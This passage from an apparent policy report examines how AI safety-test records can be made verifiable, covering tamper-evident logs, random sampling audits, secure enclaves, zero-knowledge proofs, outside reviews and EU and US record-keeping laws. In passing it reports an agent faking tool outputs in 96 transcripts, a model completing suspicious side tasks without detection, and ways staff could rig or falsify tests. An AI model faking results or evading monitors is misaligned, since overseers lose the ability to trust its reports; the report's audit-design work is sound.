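The designers used different computers and tasks, so these figures don't show which design is fastest. Beshane's two rows come from the same experiment and show that waiting for the disk makes secure logging slow. In the faster mode, the software replies while the record is still in the computer's memory, where a crash can erase it. Waiting for the disk takes more than 100 times as long. Beshane's receipts therefore include the mode used. Building and signing a Merkle tree of 100,000 existing records takes about a tenth of a second.

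Even the slow mode would add little time to a safety test. If the 1,000 attempts in the network test averaged 50 steps, saving all 50,000 steps at 242 records a second would take about three and a half minutes in total, spread over a run of almost 17 hours. A developer running far more agents at once could split the work among several logs, or save steps in groups and accept that a crash might erase the last few. The larger burden is probably the staff time needed to look after keys, arrange witnesses and investigate failed checks.

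These results come from prototypes that the designers tested themselves, and they don't establish that any AI developer protects its safety-test records this way. Abak comes closest to the subject by storing output from LightEval, a program for evaluating language models, in an experimental extension of AIREP, but says this is not evidence of outside adoption. Kao, who works for a company with patent applications on parts of the technology, refers to the use of similar designs in regulated work, such as clinical and pharmaceutical work. Kao's paper also claims to prevent equivocation, but it proves only that two different chains can't end in the same hash, so a company could still show two readers chains with different endings.

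Zhang's design has a similar gap. It protects the log from the agent, but a user with full control of the computer can stop the program and rebuild the tree. An AI company that runs its own tests has this control. Zhang's proposed remedies include publishing the root elsewhere and running the program inside secure hardware.

### False entries, missing entries and stolen keys

A tamper-evident log preserves false records as reliably as true ones. After the Hugging Face incident, investigators found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had faked a tool's output. If the harness had hashed those transcripts as soon as each attempt ended, every hash would have matched despite the faked output. Staff can also deceive readers by altering a log before the software hashes it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever holds NovaFabric's signing key can sign a false record that no later check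 will detect.

A log also can't reveal an event that nobody entered in it. Birkholz and colleagues advise readers to reject any statement without a receipt. A release committee could likewise refuse to consider a test unless the company registered the run before the model received its first task. Staff could still rehearse in private, however, and register only a test they expect to go well. Request counts at the model's gateway would be better evidence of such rehearsals than the log.

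Software can also leave gaps. NovaFabric recorded every expected call to a model or to a tool connected through MCP, a common standard for linking models to tools. But it captured only about 65% of the types of evidence its ten test scenarios required, because it doesn't yet handle some kinds of event. PunkGo deliberately leaves out actions it blocks. This may be reasonable for a personal assistant, but in a safety test a blocked attempt to reach the internet could be the most important thing the agent did.

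A thief who steals the company's signing key can add false statements in its name, but can't alter old ones without changing the root, which witnesses already hold. Stealing a timestamping authority's key does more damage, because the thief can sign tokens with any date. Adams and colleagues say that nobody can then trust any token signed with that key, even a genuine one, unless other evidence distinguishes it from a forgery. They suggest getting tokens from two authorities, or having the authority keep a list of every token it issues.

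The company might also falsely claim that its signing key was stolen, to disown an embarrassing statement. But if a timestamping authority stamped the signature on 5 February and the company says the key was stolen in June, the theft can't explain the signature.

### Deleting private data

If the company puts only salted hashes in the log and keeps the data elsewhere, it can delete personal or dangerous material from the transcripts even though nobody can edit the log.

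Suppose the entry for a red-teaming session has three fields: the tester's name, the transcript and the result. The company gives each field its own salt and computes

f_1 = H(s_1, name), f_2 = H(s_2, transcript), f_3 = H(s_3, result).

The entry in the log is H(f_1, f_2, f_3). If the tester later asks the company to erase her name, the company deletes the name and its salt, s_1, but keeps f_1. An auditor can still compute f_2 and f_3 from the remaining data, hash them together with f_1 and confirm that the result matches the log. The auditor can see that the first field once held something but can't recover it. The company has to delete s_1 because an auditor who had it could test every name on a list of employees against f_1.

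Deleting the salt also has a disadvantage, because if a former employee later produces what she says is a copy of the deleted transcript, nobody can check it against f_2. Nobody could guess a dangerous transcript word for word, so the company could delete its own copy and leave the salt with an outside body. Deleting the salt is safer for a name, which can be guessed.

Staff could also use privacy as an excuse to remove an unwelcome transcript. The remaining hash would show that something was missing, so the company should register each deletion as a new entry with the date, reason and approver. When Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system removes a secret from a record, it adds a signed statement of the removal. In a test of its repaired rules, the system removed all 14 types of planted password or key and left nine harmless decoys in place.

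Even a log of hashes can reveal information about a company's work. Birkholz and colleagues warn that by linking a log to other stored data, an observer could work out the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its products. A competitor who saw 40 new entries in one night might guess that a model was close to release. To reduce this risk, the company could register one root every evening covering all of that day's runs, even if there were none, but the recorded time of each run would be less exact.

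## Checking that the test ran as recorded

The fictional company's run log has a hash, a timestamp from 01:50 on 4 February and a receipt from a public log. An employee could still have made up all 1,000 transcripts the evening before, with help from an AI model, and never run the test. The company could also have tested a weaker checkpoint than the one recorded in the run log. To rule out either possibility, a reader needs evidence that doesn't come from the company's own file.

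| Way of checking | What a reader must trust | What the developer reveals | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider repeats the test | The outsider, and that she got the right model | The tasks and access to the model | Computing and days of expert work |
| An outsider watches the test | Her independence and attention | Whatever she sees | Her time, for the whole run |
| An outsider reads a sample of logs | The outsider, and that the list of logs is complete | The sampled transcripts | Reading time |
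| A secure chip signs the result | The chip's maker and the software on it | Hashes and the result | Slower computing, engineering work |
| A mathematical proof accompanies the result | The mathematics and the proving software | Hashes, the result and the model's general design | A very large amount of computing |

### Repeating the test

An outsider can run the same tasks on the same model and compare scores. She shouldn't expect exactly 40%, because the model's answers vary. The company's score came from 940 attempts. If the attempts are independent, two genuine runs on the same tasks should differ by more than 4.4 percentage points at most about 5% of the time:

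1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 940) = 0.044.

A second score of 41% would therefore fit the record, and 52% would not.

A matching score supports the claim about the model, but it is weak evidence that the transcripts are genuine. A company that had tried the model informally could guess the 40% score and invent the transcripts. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a different server setup.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili distinguishes running a model again, which may produce different outputs, from replaying a run, where software supplies the stored responses instead of calling the model. An auditor could extend this idea by running the recorded commands in a fresh copy of each simulated network and checking that the responses match the transcript. This would expose invented tool outputs. Replay is still immature. In tests of NovaFabric's replay feature, only two of ten runs that used tools played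 through to the end.

Outsiders rarely have time to repeat much before a release. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing Astra, according to NPR. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says that at least 20 are often necessary. After a release, the model may no longer be available, as with the research model that OpenAI deactivated after the Hugging Face attack.

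### A witness at the test

An auditor who attends the run can collect her own evidence. She can hash the weights as the server loads them, supply the random number for the first log entry, and copy each entry to her own computer as the harness writes it. When the engineer restarts the harness at 15:00, the auditor can ask why. Nobody can watch attentively for 17 hours, so she would need colleagues or a live feed.

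Staff could still deceive her. The server might load checkpoint 41800 while she watches and then pass the requests to another model. She can make this harder by bringing her own checking software and inspecting the network connections. She also sees only the run she was invited to. If the company rehearsed the test five times and invited her to the sixth, her account of the sixth may mislead readers even if it is accurate.

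A reader also has to trust the outside evaluators who observe a test, and they may have ties to the company being tested. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. NPR reports that Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools. METR discloses that some of its staff have close personal relationships with AI company staff, and that its free use of the companies' products gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

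Such ties are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers. A witness with declared ties is usually better than no witness, especially if she keeps her own copy of the log for someone else to examine.

### Sampling the logs

Reading every transcript is seldom practical, but a random sample can reveal a lot. Suppose a fraction f of the logs are false, and an auditor reads m logs chosen at random. Each log is genuine with probability 1 − f, so all m are genuine with probability (1 − f)^m. Her chance of finding at least one false log, if she would recognise any she read, is

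1 − (1 − f)^m.

If 2% of the logs are false and a reviewer reads 150 chosen at random, the chance that she reads at least one false log is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%. The number of logs she needs to read depends mainly on how rare the false ones are.

| Share of logs that are false | Logs to read for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

These figures apply to a large collection. If a run has 1,000 logs and 20 are false, reading 150 gives a slightly better chance of finding at least one false log, about 96%. At half an hour each, reading 150 logs would take 75 hours.

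The assumption that she would recognise a false log is doubtful, because an AI model can write a convincing transcript. If she recognises half of the false logs she reads, her chance of finding one falls to 78%. If she recognises one in ten, it falls to 26%. She can improve her chances by comparing each transcript with another source, such as the gateway's request count or the network traffic record.

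A sample with no false logs does not show that there are none, and a very small number can be enough to change a test's result. In the simulated bank break-in, run 59 had five successes in 20 attempts, and four were enough to raise the alarm. An employee could have prevented the alarm by falsifying two logs to show failures instead of successes. If those 20 logs were mixed with the 1,000 from the network test, a random sample of 150 would include at least one of the two false logs only 27% of the time. The auditor should read all 20 bank logs and use sampling only for the larger test.

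The formula works only if every log has the same chance of selection. If the company picks the 150 logs, it can choose them all from the 980 genuine ones, leaving the auditor no chance of finding a false log, even if she reads 900. If the company leaves run 59 off the list, an auditor who samples from that list can't learn about the run, however many other logs she reads. Even a selection made in good faith can be badly incomplete, as METR's investigators found when OpenAI first chose transcripts of the Hugging Face attack for them.

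The company and the auditor can prevent this by working in a fixed order.

1. The company gives the auditor a numbered list of all its logs, with a hash of each, before anyone knows which ones she will read.
2. She compares the list with the gateway's count of requests.
3. She draws 150 numbers with dice or from a public lottery.
4. The company hands over those logs within the hour, and she checks their hashes.
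5. She counts any missing log as false, whatever the excuse.

The short deadline in step 4 matters less than the hashes, which stop staff from rewriting a log after she has chosen it.

### What outside reviewers have seen

Reviewers of AI developers' risk reports have usually worked with less than this. A risk report is a document in which a developer argues, partly from test results, that its models pose little danger. METR has reviewed all or part of three such reports for Anthropic and has run a joint assessment of four companies.

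| Review | What METR received beyond the public report | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Unredacted report, an internal review, sample data from alignment tests, interviews with staff | Some answers stayed private |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Anthropic could veto publication |
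| Automated research, May 2026 | Survey questions, summaries of follow-up conversations, some results of internal monitoring | Anthropic could veto publication |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | The companies' most capable internal models with their raw reasoning, and details of how they used and monitored AI | Companies could redact their information or withdraw silently |

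For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgment depended on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Such questions take almost no effort, and a false answer would be a clear lie instead of an omission. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked its redactions accurately.

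Private access sometimes exposed problems with the evidence. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic privately admitted methodological problems in this test, and that the model's real performance was probably lower. The admission made METR slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments in Anthropic's report.

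The clearest correction concerned a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic's report stated that none of them believed the model met this threshold. Five had first answered differently, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the five never directly answered the question. METR told Anthropic that the statement was inaccurate and expected the company to correct it.

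METR had only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it could not check for itself how the other respondents came to change their answers. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it objected to contacting only the people whose answers implied more risk, for much the same reason that a team should not look for faults only in its alarming runs. The survey was Anthropic's main evidence that the model could not automate AI research, so an audit of the automated tests alone would have missed the problem.

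None of METR's lists of material for these three reviews includes a complete set of run logs. METR could examine Anthropic's reasoning closely, and it compared some claims with its own tests of the models, but it mostly had to accept that Anthropic's tests had run as described. METR had more independent evidence in the joint assessment of four companies because it tested their internal models itself.

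The companies' control over publication has also varied. METR (2026) published reviews of both drafts of the Opus 4.6 report and recommends the first, which covers the draft METR originally received. Anthropic could veto these reviews under a pilot arrangement that METR wants to end. The four companies could not block METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), but any of them could have left the process without the public knowing. METR says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and admits it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

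Other reports have had less scrutiny. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have asked for an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's finding on whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could help make novel weapons, had only the public evidence to work from.

Readers often can't tell how much an outside evaluator saw. The 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues graded scored an average of 0.35 out of 2 for describing access and resources, and 0.15 for explaining how the company chose and paid the evaluators. To address this, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Financial auditors already distinguish a full audit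 from a more limited review, so that investors don't mistake one for the other.

The AVERI proposal also calls for deep, secure and timely access, independent and expert auditors, and assurance that continues as risks change. Any reasonable scale would rank a review based on a company's written answers below one based on logs the auditor drew at random from a complete register. If a system card listed both METR's reviews and a full audit of the logs as "external review", giving the assurance level of each would show the difference.

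### How a secure chip signs a result

Some processors can create a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area whose memory the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run safety benchmarks inside one. For a simple version of the fictional test, it would work like this:

1. **Measure the code.** The company and the auditor agree on the software that will run the test. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of this software, called a measurement.
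2. **Seal the inputs.** The enclave creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one, in a statement signed by the chip. The company uses it to encrypt the weights of checkpoint 41800, and the auditor uses it to encrypt the tasks and the scoring program. Only this enclave can decrypt them, so neither side sees the other's secrets.
3. **Run the test.** The enclave hashes everything it has received. It then runs the model on the tasks in a sandbox, so that malicious code in the model or the test cannot interfere with the rest of the enclave.
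4. **Sign the output.** The chip signs a statement containing the measurement, the hashes of the model, the tasks and the scoring program, and the final score. The enclave publishes it in a public log.
5. **Verify the statement.** A reader checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones she expects.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes the checks in step 5 more fully. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, and the measurement must match software that the reader trusts. The statement should also contain a random number that the reader has just supplied, to show that nobody is reusing an old statement.

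Schnabl and colleagues extend the method to the released product. A second enclave loads the model for customers, starts only if the model's hash matches the audited one, and signs each answer. This could show which model is running on someone else's server, which a hash alone cannot do.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) in an enclave on Amazon's cloud service. The researchers gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the prototype with three setups that had no enclave.

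| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | Graphics processor (GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

Running the test in the enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as running it on the same number of ordinary cores. Schnabl and colleagues also report a cost 21.7 times that of running it on a GPU, but that figure is for the ordinary cores. By their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. At 1.84 tokens a second, a model would take two and three-quarter hours to write 18,200 tokens, compared with a minute and a half on the GPU.

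Most of this overhead comes from running a language model without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with built-in protection to cost perhaps five times as much as normal, but did not build one. The protected GPUs they considered did not support running a model across many GPUs at once, as the largest models require. The technology is moving into commercial use. Bicakci describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model inside a protected virtual machine and publishes which versions of the model and its instructions it has approved.

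Testing a compressed model also raises again the question of whether the model tested is the same as the one released. The enclave can certify that it made the compressed weights from the full ones, and Schnabl and colleagues say this would let a company release the full model based on an audit of the compressed one. But this proves only where the compressed model came from. In the prototype, the uncompressed model on the GPU scored 7.5 points higher, partly because the two models could take in different amounts of text. With a gap that large, an audit of the compressed model could miss a dangerous ability in the full one.

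An agent test would be even harder to check. The prototype's benchmarks consist of separate questions, while the network test has 200 simulated networks that respond to the model's commands. If those networks ran outside the enclave, the company could feed the model false responses, and the chip would still sign the resulting score.

### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly found ways around such protection. Schnabl and colleagues cite three kinds of attack. In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers secrets from indirect signs, such as changes in the encrypted memory. In another, the machine's main software sends false interrupt signals to disrupt the protected program. In a memory aliasing attack, the attacker secretly makes two addresses refer to the same piece of memory and so gains access to data that should be out of reach.

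This technology is usually used to protect a customer's data from a cloud provider that has little interest in stealing it. In a safety test, however, the company that wants a low score may own the machine and have months of unsupervised access to it. A signed result is therefore more trustworthy if it comes from a data centre that the company does not control. Readers still have to trust the chip's maker, and in the prototype this was Amazon, which also owned the data centre.

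The signed statement identifies the software in the enclave, so readers can reject versions with known weaknesses. A result signed in February is harder to judge if researchers find a weakness in June, because the company may have used the weakness before anyone else knew about it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on chips from several makers, so that readers can choose which to trust. However, this would put the weights and tasks on every system, and a flaw in any one could leak them.

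### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. A company can use one to prove that weights with a given hash produce a given output from a given input, without showing anyone the weights or requiring the reader to trust a chip.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for checking that a test ran as recorded. The system works for many kinds of model and uses zkSNARKs, a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check.

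1. Software converts the model into a long list of arithmetic constraints. For instance, multiplying an input by a weight and adding another number might become two constraints, one for each operation.
2. The software creates a large proving key for the company and a small verification key for readers.
3. The company runs the model on the test as usual and saves each input and output.
4. For each pair, it computes a proof that the secret weights satisfy every constraint and match the published hash.
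5. It bundles the proofs with the results. A reader checks them with the verification key and adds up the score.

The company can also prove only the final score and keep the individual answers private. Either way, the system reveals the general type of model. The proofs are easy to check but take a great deal of computation to make.

| Model | Parameters | Time to make one proof | Time to check it | Size of proving key |
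|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 MB |
| Image generator (one part) | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 16 GB |
| Small language model (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 219 GB |

The language model has fewer parameters than the image generator, but takes almost 20 times as long to prove because it performs more operations. A language model also needs a separate proof for each token it writes. At 46 minutes per token, a 1,000-token answer would take 32 days to prove on one machine, though many machines could share the work. The Llama model that Schnabl and colleagues tested has about 32,000 times as many parameters as nanoGPT.

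Researchers have since produced proofs for more kinds of neural network, but the time and memory each proof needs still depend heavily on the model's design and the length of the text. In April 2026, Bicakci judged that proofs still required too much computation for language models with tens of billions of parameters, and saw them as a medium- to long-term alternative to secure chips. For now, developers can't use these proofs for routine tests of their largest models.

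To save work, a company could run the whole test normally, commit to the results, and then prove only the outputs that an auditor picks at random. By the same sampling formula, if 2% of the tokens came from a different model, proving 150 random tokens would expose this with 95% probability. For nanoGPT, those proofs would take about five days on one machine. South and colleagues propose random challenges of this kind, mainly for checking a model after its release.

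### A weak prompt, a misleading task set and a human tester

The technical methods cover only some parts of the fictional company's claim that its model is safe to release because it solved 40% of the network tasks.

| Part of the claim | Secure chip | Zero-knowledge proof | Another way to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model with this hash gave these answers | Yes | Yes, for small models | Repeating the test |
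| The answers add up to 40% | Yes, if scoring ran in the enclave | Yes, if the proof covers scoring | Recounting from the logs |
| The simulated networks responded as recorded | Only if they ran in the enclave | Not from a proof about the model alone | Reissuing the commands |
| No unreported run scored higher | No | No | Run register and request counts |
| The prompt brought out the model's full ability | No | No | Experts trying to beat the score |
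| The tasks resemble real attacks | No | No | Review by security specialists |
| 40% is low enough for release | No | No | The release committee's reasons |

In the pilot, the model scored 31% with prompt 6 and 38% with prompt 7. If the company had used prompt 6 in the final test, a chip would have signed the lower score, and every hash would have matched. An auditor who could read the prompt might suspect that a better prompt existed, but she would have to try others to find out.

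The company could also try ten prompts in ten enclaves and keep only the lowest score. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, each enclave publishes a signed statement before it receives the model, so a reader might notice that ten enclaves started but only one result was published. But whoever runs the machine could disconnect it before it published anything, and Schnabl and colleagues don't consider attacks that only block communication.

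A misleading set of tasks would pass verification just as easily. Suppose all 200 tasks require the model to click through a graphical program, which it can't do because its only tools are a command line and Python. It might score 2%, and even a flawless proof of that score wouldn't show how well it can break into networks. Secret tasks make this problem harder to spot, because readers see only a hash. South and colleagues concede that a verified result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor and a regulator agree on the tasks beforehand, so the quality of the test depends on them instead of the company.

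Human red-teaming is the hardest kind of test to verify. A chip could certify that a model gave certain answers to certain messages, but not who typed the messages or how hard they tried. This matters for serious claims such as Anthropic's finding on novel weapons for Mythos 5.1, which relied partly on tests run by people.

An auditor can check a human testing session by attending part of it unannounced or by interviewing the testers separately afterwards. The auditor could ask each tester which approaches failed, what they would have tried with another week, and whether anyone discouraged them from pursuing a result. If a tester's answers don't match the notes they wrote at the end of each session, the auditor will know where to look further.

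## Legal duties to keep records and reasons to write less

An auditor can compare testers' answers with their notes only if the testers wrote notes and the company kept them. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers of the most capable models to document their safety tests or publish something about them. None explicitly requires developers to keep their run logs. Only New York set a standard for how soon staff had to record a test, and it has since repealed that standard.

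### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain. Its second section applies only to models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Their developers must describe in detail how they evaluated the model, including the criteria, metrics and results, and any adversarial testing, such as red-teaming.

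Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. Expert groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted its safety part, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). Under Measure 10.1, a developer that signs the code must keep a detailed description of its evaluations, including their strategies and results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

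A careful twenty-page report on the network-intrusion test would probably satisfy this measure. The measure doesn't mention transcripts, so the fictional company could write the report and delete all 1,000 of them. Nobody could then check the nine corrected scores. Elsewhere, the chapter mentions giving the AI Office evaluation data and code, but only as an example of how to show that a test is reproducible.

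The rule on decisions is looser. Signatories must "keep track of" the key decisions in their risk assessment, but they don't have to compile the information until the AI Office asks for it. The company could therefore write its first full account of the February release meeting three years later. That account might be reliable if the company worked from dated minutes and emails, but the measure doesn't require minutes.

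The Safety and Security Chapter says, in a recital on serious incidents, that developers need to document relevant information beforehand because it may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they hear of an incident. The same reasoning applies to ordinary tests. The Chapter sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. If the developer doesn't yet have some of the required facts, its report must say so. The developer must keep the documentation for at least five years.

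A separate chapter, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025, archived in AGORA), covers the basic documentation that all general-purpose models need. Signatories must protect this documentation from "unintended alterations" and keep earlier versions for ten years. Those versions would help a reader detect rewriting, but the chapter doesn't require hashes or timestamps.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a recall. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on grounds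 that include giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. If the Commission asked for every run of the simulated bank task, and the company supplied only the run with one success, the company could be fined for giving incomplete information even though everything it supplied was true.

### California's published summaries

California's SB 53 (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Before or when they release a model, these developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can publish these summaries in a system card.

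The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Tests for sycophancy would usually fall outside this definition.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This is the law's only retention period, and it covers only redacted material. The fictional company must therefore keep a paragraph on the bank task if it blacks that paragraph out, but the law doesn't clearly require it to keep anything about the task if it never mentions it.

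The law prohibits a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

A committee analysis from the California Assembly describes an earlier draft of the law that would have required annual outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the audit industry time to grow. The final law doesn't require audits. A later analysis from the California Legislature lists other changes, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections. Removing contractors could affect outside red-teamers, who may have seen things that never reached the company's files.

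*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. The report calls for stronger evaluation and assessment in the state. That recommendation seems right, because SB 53 doesn't specify which records companies must keep so that officials can check a summary against them.

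### The duty that New York dropped

New York came closest to requiring a reliable test record. The bill its legislature passed in 2025, available in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required large developers to record their tests and results "as and when reasonably possible", in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. Developers had to keep these records while the model was in use and for five years afterward. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

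Under this rule, the fictional company would have needed to record its prompt, tools, limits and harness version. One sentence in the system card reporting 40% would not have been enough. The rule would not have required a record of why the chair refused to rerun the crashed tasks, since another team can replicate the procedure without knowing the reason. "Reasonably possible" could also excuse some delay, but a reviewer who filled in ten forms on the morning of the release meeting would have found it hard to justify waiting that long.

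New York later dropped the duty. The governor signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed those changes into law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The official text of the amendments, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the whole earlier article with one modelled closely on California's law. The new article doesn't mention replicating tests. Under the original bill's timetable, the duty could have been in force for about a week at most. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official statute page, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

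The amendment also reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The earlier bill banned knowing omissions as well as false statements. The new law bans materially false or misleading statements, with the same good-faith exception as California's law. A true report that left out the bank task's first run might still be misleading, but prosecutors would find it harder to argue that it broke the law.

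New York's new law lets a state office add reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office might use this power to ask for test settings or the number of runs. It is less certain whether the office could require developers to keep complete internal records.

### Illinois's audits

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the first state law to require independent audits of these developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its disclosure rules resemble California's, but developers must also publish their risk assessment summaries in a machine-readable format.

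From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it complies with these rules and with its own published safety framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the work. Her signed report must describe her methods, the information she reviewed, any material departures from the rules and the state of the company's internal controls. The company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and keep the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

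New York once set the same retention period for test records, but Illinois applies it to the audit report. An auditor could certify in 2028 that the fictional company's files supported its claims, and by 2032 the company might have kept her report but not the files. To protect its secrets, the company may also forbid her to take notes, copy documents or remove them from its premises. This would reduce the risk of leaks but make it harder for anyone else to check her work. If she couldn't copy even the hashes of the logs she had read, a later investigator couldn't tell whether the company had since replaced those logs.

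Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

There is no comparable federal duty. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a signatory that kept poor records would face no penalty under it.

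### Prompt recording and retention

| | EU (Act and Code) | California | New York, from 2027 | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information on tests | Detailed description of strategies and results | Published summary of risk assessments | Published summary of risk assessments | Published summary; yearly audit from 2028 |
| Deadline | Must stay up to date | By release | By release | By release |
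| Rule on recording tests promptly | None explicit | None | None | None |
| Retention | 10 years after the model goes on the market | 5 years, for redacted information | 5 years, for redacted information | 5 years, for redacted information; audit report for time in use plus 5 years |
| Who can see more than the public | The AI Office, on request | State officials, for summaries of risks from internal use | State officials, for summaries of risks from internal use | The auditor; state officials, for summaries of risks from internal use |
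| Maximum penalty for a false statement | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All four regimes mainly require a document to exist by a certain point. A developer that wrote its whole account of testing the day before release could meet the deadline in any of the states. The EU's duty to keep documentation up to date offers some protection, because a developer that tests a model over several months can't leave the document blank until the end. But staff can still update it after they know the results.

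A fixed five-year period can also run out while people are still using a model. If the fictional company keeps its model on sale for six years, it could delete the unredacted details of the original tests a year before it withdraws the model. Keeping records for the length of deployment plus five years avoids this. The company would then keep them for eight years if the model was in use for three, and for twelve years if it was in use for seven, compared with the EU's ten years.

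### Lawsuits and legal privilege

Despite these duties, a developer has reasons to write as little as possible. The most obvious is that its documents may be used against it in court.

A company's test records can be used against it in court. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a case about a Ford Pinto that caught fire after a collision, the plaintiffs used Ford's own crash test results to show that the company had known the fuel tank was vulnerable. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million. A manager could conclude from the case that Ford should have fixed the tank, or that it should have kept fewer records.

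Pre-release testing has since become an issue in an AI case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week to launch before a competitor. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the death. Because the allegation is about how long the testing took, the times in run logs would be more useful evidence than the scores. The allegation doesn't show what such logs contain, or that a court has ordered OpenAI to produce them.

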